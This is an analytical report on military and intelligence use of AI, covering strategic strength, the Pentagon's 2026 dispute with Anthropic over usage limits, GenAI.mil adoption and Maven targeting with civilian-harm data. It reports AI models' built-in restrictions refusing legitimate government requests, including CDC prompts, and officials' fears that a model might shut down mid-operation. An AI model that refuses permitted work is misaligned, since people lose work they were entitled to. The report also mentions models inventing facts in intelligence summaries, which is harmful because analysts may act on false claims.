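# Military and National-Security Use of AI as a Source of Strategic Strength

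## What strategic strength is and how AI could add to it

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the ministries that direct them use AI to sort intelligence, watch borders and people, find flaws in software, draft and test war plans, and support the threats and defences that deter other states from attacking. The Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis since 2017, at first with programs built for a single task, such as recognising objects in images. It now also uses frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which can read, write, program and plan.

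The United States and China are the two leading states. The main American users are the Pentagon (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks. In China the main user is the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Allied governments mostly depend on others for the strongest models, which come from private laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies called integrators connect these models to military data and software. The best known is Palantir, the American company behind the Maven Smart System. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, describes Maven as a platform for analysing and fusing sensor data. The model an officer uses can change for reasons unrelated to the officer's work. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks*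 (2026) reports that Palantir removed Anthropic's Claude models from Pentagon platforms when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits on use.

How much strength any of this gives a state is in dispute. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an industry audience in June 2026 that one could fairly call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). A few months earlier, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, which sells such models, had judged in *AI and International Security* that either AI was not yet capable enough for its output to change the foundations of a nation's power, or people had not yet found the methods to make it do so. Comparing these two statements requires a definition of strength.

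### Strength as an effect on other states

Strategic strength is a state's ability to deter, compel or withstand other states. Deterring means persuading another government not to do something it would otherwise do. Compelling means making it take an action or stop one. Withstanding means continuing to function, and keeping one's own policy, under attack or pressure. All three depend on the other state too, so an inventory of one country's assets is not enough to determine how strong it is. A missile shield helps a good deal against a neighbour with missiles but very little against one that relies on sabotage and embargoes.

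Official usage is looser. The *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (White House, 2025) calls strength "the best deterrent" and concludes that the country must have the strongest economy, the most advanced technologies, a healthy culture and the most capable military. These are reasonable ingredients of strength, and elsewhere the strategy treats the economy, the technology sector, the armed forces, alliances and "soft power" as separate assets. A large economy helps pay for strength and gives leverage over countries that want to sell into its market, but it still has to be converted into something other states must take into account. Prestige is further removed from strength. A country whose laboratory tops the rankings will attract engineers and customers, but a rival's military planners may admire the laboratory's model without changing their plans.

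Battlefield success is the easiest of the three to mistake for strength. Ratcliffe described how American special forces in Venezuela, with the help of CIA intelligence, seized President Nicolás Maduro less than four minutes after landing. Whether the raid made the United States strategically stronger depends on what other governments did differently afterwards, which its speed doesn't show. M.L.R. Smith, a strategic theorist, gives the underlying reason in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026): strategy relates means to political ends, against opponents who respond. A faster strike improves the means but doesn't by itself achieve the political end.

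Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening harm in return, with nuclear retaliation as the extreme case. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes deterrence by denial as denying adversaries the benefits they might expect from an attack. It counts technological resilience towards this, including systems that degrade gradually under attack instead of collapsing. Both kinds of deterrence depend on what the adversary expects, so a capability can deter only adversaries who at least suspect it exists. A secret defence still has some value because it helps the state withstand an attack it failed to deter. This matters for AI because governments classify so much of its military use.

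### From a model to an adversary's decision

For AI to add to strategic strength in this sense, five things have to hold:

1. Existence: a capable model exists.
2. Access: the state can use it.
3. Fielding: trained people use it regularly in real operations.
4. Output: it improves something they produce, such as reports, targets, plans or a list of software flaws.
5. Effect: the improved output changes what an adversary does.

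Suppose a medium-sized American ally fears sabotage of its electricity grid. It wants a frontier model to search the grid's control software for flaws that an attacker could use. Engineers would repair them, and the adversary would conclude an attack was no longer worth trying. This plan is deterrence by denial, and it can fail at any of the five links.

It fails at existence if no model copes with the decades-old software on which the grid runs. The ally can do little about that itself, since, as Pruet and colleagues note, only a few countries produce frontier models. It may be lucky, though, because AI looks like a general-purpose technology: one that, like electricity, spreads through most of an economy and keeps improving. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models tend to get better at mathematics, coding and writing all at once. A laboratory that sets out to sell a better programming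 assistant may thus produce a better finder of software flaws, without any defence ministry having asked for one. The same authors argue from history that such technologies have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Their examples include the marine chronometer, a clock made for commercial navigation that let navies fix their longitude and reach countries once safe from them. (Whether civilian AI counts as strategic strength in its own right is a separate dispute.)

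Access to a model depends on whether it is hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on the computers of its supplier or the supplier's cloud partner, and the supplier can change or withdraw it. Each customer gets a particular version, with its own capabilities, conditions and safeguards (the training, filters and access rules that stop the model from helping with certain tasks). The ally in the example may get a version that refuses to look for vulnerabilities at all. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model themselves. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, but the user has to supply the computers and the expertise, and may have to accept a weaker model.

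Losing access to an AI model is a real possibility. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in 2026 the US administration briefly cut foreigners off from Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and then lifted the ban. Americans have also faced restrictions. In July the Air Force told military contractors to remove Anthropic products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by September 1, but within a month it told them they could disregard the order for now. The NSA kept using Mythos throughout. One official who had recently left said that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

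Secret data raises a further access problem. Governments keep it on classified networks separate from the public internet, so a model that runs only on a company's ordinary servers cannot read it. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, the middle of the three American grades, while Level 7 is for highly restricted data. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on both. If the ally's grid operator keeps its network plans on a classified system and has no such agreement, the model will search for flaws without the most useful information.

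Failures in fielding are harder to notice. The ally may buy a licence and then spend years on security approval, or train nobody to use the tool. Ratcliffe said that buying a new technology at the CIA used to take as long as 24 months, and the security assessment at least nine more, so the product was out of date when it arrived. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months. Even quick installation does not guarantee successful fielding. A Pentagon official boasted of integrating a Google Gemini model within four days of its commercial release, but that speed is not a measure of how many people changed the way they work. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on assimilation, and compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Black (2026) likewise argues in *Strategic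 Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that the effect on the military balance depends on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology.

It is not obvious whether China or the United States can field military AI faster. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that China has the edge because Beijing can put its technology companies to work for the military at once, while Washington has to pass a law. Evidence in K. Tristan Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* points the other way. In 2019, the PLA's own newspaper complained that civilian participation in military programmes was slow or stalling in some regions. China's newest plan still promises "green channels" to speed civilian technology into the military, which a government with full command of its companies would hardly need. Tang takes the promise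 as a sign that the obstacles persist.

At the output link, the ally's engineers may receive a long list of flaws, many of them trivial, and be able to repair the serious ones only when a power station is offline. The grid would then be nearly as exposed as before, even though the tool works and people use it every day. Counting the serious flaws that remain unrepaired would reveal this failure, which would not show up in a count of the flaws found.

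Even a well-defended grid may have no effect on an adversary, which might not notice the repairs, might never have planned an attack, or might turn to the water supply or the telephone network instead. When there is an effect, it sometimes shows up in budgets. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*, report a tenfold rise in the alliance's cyberdefence spending. If AI-assisted intrusions caused even part of that rise, the attackers have changed how NATO spends its money. The White House hopes to do something similar to its rivals by fielding strike forces that push them to spend on expensive air and missile defences instead of offensive weapons. Making an opponent spend is a weaker result than making it back down, but it can be observed.

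Evidence grows scarcer along the chain from a model's capability to its effect on an adversary. Outsiders can test a public model, contracts show who has access, and user counts roughly indicate how widely a system has been fielded, but agencies keep most of their outputs secret. To establish the effect, an analyst would need to know what the adversary would otherwise have done, and governments seldom disclose that they decided against an attack.

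### AI in official accounts of national power

American documents of 2025 and 2026 treat AI as part of national power for several reasons, which do not all fit together well. One is that technology supports every other national asset. The White House's 2025 strategy credits the technology sector with supporting the economy, giving the military a qualitative edge and strengthening American influence abroad. It names AI among the fields that "will decide the future of military power". The White House's science and technology strategy of August 2026 lists AI and autonomy, undersea technology, and space technology as the three priorities for battlefield dominance.

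Rivalry is another reason for adopting military AI. The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor, and says AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. The Pentagon has concluded from this rivalry that it must move quickly. In January 2026, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) ordered an "AI-first" force, with the newest models in use within 30 days of public release and AI tools for three million staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what their users intend. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of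 Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) interprets the strategy as making AI central to national power. It also warns that the strategy makes the armed forces dependent on data and models that an adversary can corrupt.

The August strategy is more cautious. The White House concedes "significant uncertainty" about what some fast-moving technologies will mean for national security, and when. It wants the United States to lead in AI partly as a hedge against being surprised by a breakthrough elsewhere. This is a better argument than the one from speed because it does not depend on knowing already that AI will be decisive. It also gives less support to haste, because hedging against surprise requires understanding the newest systems but not putting each of them into service within a month.

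Beijing similarly presents technological dominance as a core goal of national security, according to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026). The plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritises what the PLA calls "intelligentised" warfare, which Janes associates with AI, autonomous systems and networked information. Among allies, the clearest sign of a similar position is NATO's use of its Maven system. NATO announced in August 2026 that the system had reached full operational capability, and Smith notes that some 550 people used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre.

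Unlike nuclear weapons, which states built and kept, frontier AI models come from private companies that sell them to the public. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The White House accepts that companies contribute critical capabilities "that the government does not possess". A government can therefore call AI part of its national power even though a company decides whether the model exists and, within the law, who may use it.

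Most of the Pentagon's measures of success fall in the middle of the chain. Hegseth called adoption rates and cycle time "decisive variables" and ordered further measures of usage and mission impact. In May, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* reported that more than 1.3 million people had used the department's GenAI.mil platform in five months, and that many tasks now took days instead of months. The user count measures fielding, while the time savings, reported without examples, concern output. Of the seven flagship projects in the January strategy, only Project Grant is explicitly about deterrence. Its one-line description promises "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" but does not define what change in an adversary's behaviour would count as a result.

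## Bringing commercial AI models into military and intelligence networks

To bring a commercial model to military users, the government signs a contract, agrees with the supplier on permitted uses, approves the model's security, installs it on a network for each classification level, connects it to data and existing software, and trains people. The government repeats much of this when a better model appears. The American case is unusually well documented because the Pentagon and Anthropic spent most of 2026 in court over the terms of use, and the evidence they filed also describes the other stages.

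### From contract to daily use

In 2025 the Pentagon's CDAO signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon may have spent far less than that.

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon dates from July 2025, but the Pentagon was already using Claude by then. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had worked with Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had accessed Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, through other companies' platforms. Those companies, not the Pentagon, had accepted Anthropic's usage policy. A ministry can therefore come to rely on a model before negotiating with the laboratory that makes it.

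Anthropic's policy was looser for the Pentagon than for the public. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. Safeguards inside a model, by contrast, can stop a user immediately. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. The agency had a legitimate purpose but was using the ordinary commercial version, which was the wrong one for its work. Anthropic and its partners later fixed the problem.

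Security approval covers the company, the cloud service and then each new model. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the grades for sensitive but unclassified data. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before it goes into use, without supervision from Anthropic. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models.

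Approval to handle data at one security level does not carry over to the next. The models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, are approved for Level 5, which does not cover secret material, so an analyst cannot paste a secret report into them. Secret material needs a separate installation on a classified network. Once a Claude model was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also could not send updates, since a newer Claude has to replace the old one completely. A supplier would therefore find it harder to withdraw a model overnight from a military network than from the public internet, but it still decides what the next version will be like.

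Connecting a model to data is partly a bureaucratic problem, because offices guard their files. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered every part of the Pentagon to deliver a catalogue of its data within 30 days. He also gave offices seven days to justify refusing any CDAO request for data. Less is public about training personnel. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in July a task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps.

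### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's order about data was part of the AI strategy of January 9, which was meant to speed up nearly every stage. The Department of War named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the strategy, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI, Agent Network develops agents for tasks from campaign planning to carrying out a strike, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is about deterrence. The last two are for the whole workforce. GenAI.mil gives models to three million staff, and Enterprise Agents works out how to build agents for office tasks.

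The rules that accompany the projects may matter more. Meeting the 30-day deadline for new models is to be a primary criterion for buying them. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include the words "any lawful use". Software must be modular enough for another company to replace a component without the original contractor's help. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Substantial statutory requirements remain. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence authorisation act for 2026 set binding provisions while Hegseth was demanding wartime speed.

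GenAI.mil shows how the 30-day rule works in practice. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials promised that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. OpenAI announced its part on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported the planned launch date, but ChatGPT Mil and Grok went live on August 31, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described months of security testing before the launch.

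The 30-day target is not directly comparable with the 203 days, because it applies to new models from suppliers that already have a delivery schedule with the CDAO. The Pentagon can integrate these models very quickly, as it did with a Gemini model in four days. Admitting a new supplier is slower, so a government that wants a second supplier in an emergency has to admit it well in advance.

### The dispute over permitted use

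Claude was never available on the portal. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must first remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also objected that current statutes do not address new forms of domestic surveillance that AI makes possible. If so, a promise to stay within the law does little to resolve the objection, since a practice may be lawful only because no legislator foresaw it. Amodei added that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he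 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's case concerned who controls the military's use of AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memorandum that warned Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, and cited two incidents. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the questions raised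 doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

The telephone call is the more serious of these, because a commander who needs a company's permission in the middle of an operation cannot count on getting it, however reasonable the company is. The questions about the raid are weaker evidence. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection.

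On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, under two laws.

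### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results differ partly because the designations rest on different laws. The older law, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

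Lin based much of her reasoning on the government's conduct. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim, and the government then argued that a future version might be compromised before delivery. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Agencies were also working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin set the designation aside and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

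Even before this ruling, the government's lawyers had described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, and even to write software for the Pentagon's national-security systems.

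Anthropic lost under the second law, a broader one passed in 2018. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas read the statute as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The test, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

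Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the statute as requiring deception, because the verbs around it include "sabotage", and reasoned that a supplier that openly enforces its contract does not deceive anyone. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint, though CCIA, an industry association, had backed Anthropic in court and its members include potential contractors.

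The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but the two courts conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because the company refused a contract term. The statements and the refusal came within the same few days, which makes the motive hard to establish.

They are closer on the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model. When the company told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch", the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". A supplier's leverage over a classified network therefore comes mainly from training the next version. The more often a military replaces its models, the more often it has to trust the company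 that trains them, which is a drawback of Hegseth's 30-day rule that he did not mention in the strategy.

As of late November 2026, the designation under the 2018 law remained in force, but the one under section 3252 did not. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). After Lin's ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

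### How long the switch took

The Pentagon continued removing Claude while the litigation was under way. Lin had suspended the section 3252 designation in March, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

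OpenAI announced a replacement deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break on February 27, but moving the work took much longer. On September 10, 195 days after the break, Michael told reporters that about 90% had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reports. On that schedule, the whole switch would take 215 days. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had allowed 180 days, a limit that expired at the start of September. Michael did not say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, so the remaining 10% could be anything from a few minor leftovers to the hardest applications.

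Seven months is a long time for a department that wants to replace components "at commercial velocity". Claude was deeply embedded in the software of the military and its contractors, so engineers had to find each use, connect another model and test the result. The work that ran through Palantir, including the Maven system, had moved months before September. The department's circumstances were fairly favourable, because Anthropic had offered to help with the move and the government required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A state whose supplier stopped at once, or refused to provide the next version, could face a similar delay with nothing to use while it waited.

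Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model", because that model might just as easily have fallen behind its rivals. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He is a party to the contract dispute and gave no measurements, but the argument for several suppliers holds regardless of who was right in the dispute or which model is best.

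Using more than one supplier takes more work because each needs its own approval, tests and connections to data. A contract with a second laboratory gives little protection if its model has never run on the network that the first laboratory's model runs on. A useful test is to move one real task to the second model each quarter and record how long it takes to get usable output.

### Why user counts hide shallow fielding

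GenAI.mil's growth looks like a success. The portal had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and by September it had more than two million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

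These counts do not all measure the same thing. The 1.5 million people Constantin calls "daily users" are probably everyone who had ever tried the portal. In May the Pentagon announced that 1.3 million people had used it at any time in its first five months, so it is unlikely that more than that were using it every day six weeks later. The September number is more informative because it covers one week, and it is about two-thirds of the three million people Hegseth intended the portal for.

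Even a sound weekly count doesn't show what people do with the tool. One American official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This is one anonymous person's estimate and compares different products, so it should not be applied to the whole Pentagon. The explanation is that the official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, build agents in it or use it inside an email inbox. The sailors at Pearl Harbor were learning to build agents in July, so access may vary by unit. Someone without these connections has to copy text into a chat window, copy the answer out and do every remaining step by hand.

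This official, a colleague whose agents handle a whole workflow, and a clerk who asks one question a week each count as one user. The model could improve a great deal without closing the gap between the official and the colleague, because the time is spent on the steps around it. The August additions did not change this much. According to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), ChatGPT Mil began with chat, files, projects and customised assistants, with more features to follow. Its suggested uses included filling in travel forms.

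Usage counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to usefulness. Another official had told staff not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once. The aim was partly to make them learn, which is sensible, but each run adds to usage whether or not it improves the work. Hegseth's strategy strengthens the incentive to raise usage because it makes future funding depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact, and usage is by far the easier to increase.

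*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives a somewhat better figure. If "power users" means frequent users, and if the figure covers roughly the same period as the two million weekly users, about three in four weekly users were occasional ones. Comparing the time needed to finish and check a report or plan before and after the tool arrived would show more about how deep the fielding is. It would also help to know which official systems the model can read from and write to, and what work would stop if it were removed.

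The Pentagon spent more than half a year removing Claude from its classified work. Some of the delay was no doubt paperwork, but the difficulty also showed that Claude had become part of how people worked, even though no public user count had drawn attention to its use. It is not clear that GenAI.mil, which has two million weekly users, has become part of their work in the same way.

The Pentagon's use of commercial AI may soon become harder for outsiders to judge. In September Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office, though the change marks no technical advance. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website named only its two top officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople would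 not confirm who was running the Maven programme.

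## Using AI to analyse intelligence and choose targets

Intelligence analysts turn photographs, intercepted messages and written reports into judgements that a commander or minister can act on. Their agencies collect far more material than people can read or watch, so they often use AI to pick out what a person should look at first. Armed forces use the same tools to choose targets, and a mistake in that analysis can kill people within hours.

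### From raw material to a report

Intelligence analysts use AI first to sort what has been collected. Image-recognition software marks vehicles, ships and new buildings in drone video and satellite photographs, so analysts can skip hours of footage in which nothing happens. Other programs transcribe intercepted calls, translate them and rank them by likely importance. A language model can then link related reports, even when they spell the same officer's name differently, and draft a summary. Other software alerts analysts to changes from the usual pattern, such as fuel lorries arriving at a normally empty airfield.

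American commanders describe the benefits mostly as time saved. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, collects several of their statements. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, said AI had helped to cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command said intelligence that once took 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now took two or three seconds. Speed is easier to report than accuracy, because measuring accuracy requires someone to go back later and find out what was really at the site.

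Language models sometimes invent facts. In a summary of forty reports, a model may write that a general visited a base on Tuesday when no report mentions a visit, and the invented sentence will read just like the true ones around it. An agency can catch many of these errors by requiring a link from each statement to its source report and having someone check a sample of the links.

Links to source reports don't help with stale records, because the report contains the statement, which was true when its author wrote it ten years ago. Only a new photograph, or a rule that flags old entries, will expose the error.

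An adversary may also plant false evidence. Armies used decoys long before AI, but software that mistakes a plywood missile launcher for a real one will repeat the mistake wherever the enemy puts another. One sign that decoys are fooling the software is that the enemy keeps firing at the same rate while the count of destroyed launchers goes up.

When software is reliable, analysts stop checking it. If a tool is right 98 times in 100, its users learn that checking usually finds no error, and they reject almost none of its suggestions. They would also reject almost none if the tool were perfect, so a low rejection rate doesn't show whether they are still checking. A supervisor can test this by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

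### How Maven produces a target

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented military use of these tools. It is a decision-support system, which combines data and recommends actions to a human who decides. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, the Pentagon first worked with Google on Project Maven, but Google left in 2018 after protests and Palantir replaced it. A five-year contract in 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

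Suppose an enemy hides a missile launcher in a warehouse. Maven would handle it roughly as follows:

1. Sensor feeds: drones, radar and satellites send in images and signals, and written reports arrive alongside them.
2. Object detection: a computer-vision model, which engineers have trained on many hours of aerial footage, marks a shape in the video as a probable launcher.
3. Fusion: the software puts that detection on one map with other evidence about the same place, including the military's existing record of the warehouse.
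4. Recommendation: the warehouse appears on a ranked list of proposed targets.
5. Human review: people check what the building is, whether the law allows an attack and which civilians are nearby, and a commander approves or refuses.
6. Strike: planners assign an aircraft or missile, and its crew carries out the attack.
7. Assessment: analysts compare images from before and after, and update the record.

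Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes planners building a strike plan in a single program by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Much of the time saved comes from no longer copying information between separate systems, so a military could save a good part of it with better-connected software that doesn't use AI.

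Errors arise mainly in detection and fusion, and the two stages produce different kinds. Maven's early detection models performed poorly. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, which puts the first models' accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Those models are years old, so the figures don't show how accurate the present system is. But they are a reason to ask any supplier where it tested its detector, since accuracy measured in one place may not hold in another.

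Even a correct detection can lead to a bad strike. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his account. Detecting a vehicle does not show whether the people inside are a threat, and the commander had little time to find out.

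The danger in fusion, when data from different sources is combined, is that a record may be out of date. Buildings don't move, so they often get onto a target list because of how they are labelled in a database, without any new detection. Any error in the database then appears on the same screen as that morning's drone footage and can look just as current.

Language models came later. According to the Washington Institute, Claude provided "an additional reasoning layer within Maven" by the time of the 2026 war with Iran. It was still in use when the war began because the Pentagon had only just started replacing Anthropic's models. The New York Times (2026) describes a more modest role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar,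 2026) reports that the government also said in a lawsuit that it used Grok to enable strikes on Iran. Unlike a detector, which can only mark objects, a language model can read the files about them and answer an officer's questions in plain words. It also adds the risk of invented facts to a system whose earlier mistakes were mostly about shapes in images.

Other states are acquiring similar tools. For years, Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to generate target recommendations. CENTCOM reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and it has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

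### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. In Somalia, Shabibi tried to test claims that such systems protect civilians and make strikes more accurate. The Pentagon introduced Maven's computer vision there, at Baledogle Airbase, in December 2017, according to Manson. The first models had been trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, so Somalia should have been a fairly favourable place to use them.

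The method was a simple comparison. Airwars keeps records of alleged American strikes in Somalia and of the civilians reported killed or injured in each. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The results, as Bot Mutiny gives them, were:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
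| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes grew 2.4 times. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Chance could easily explain the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

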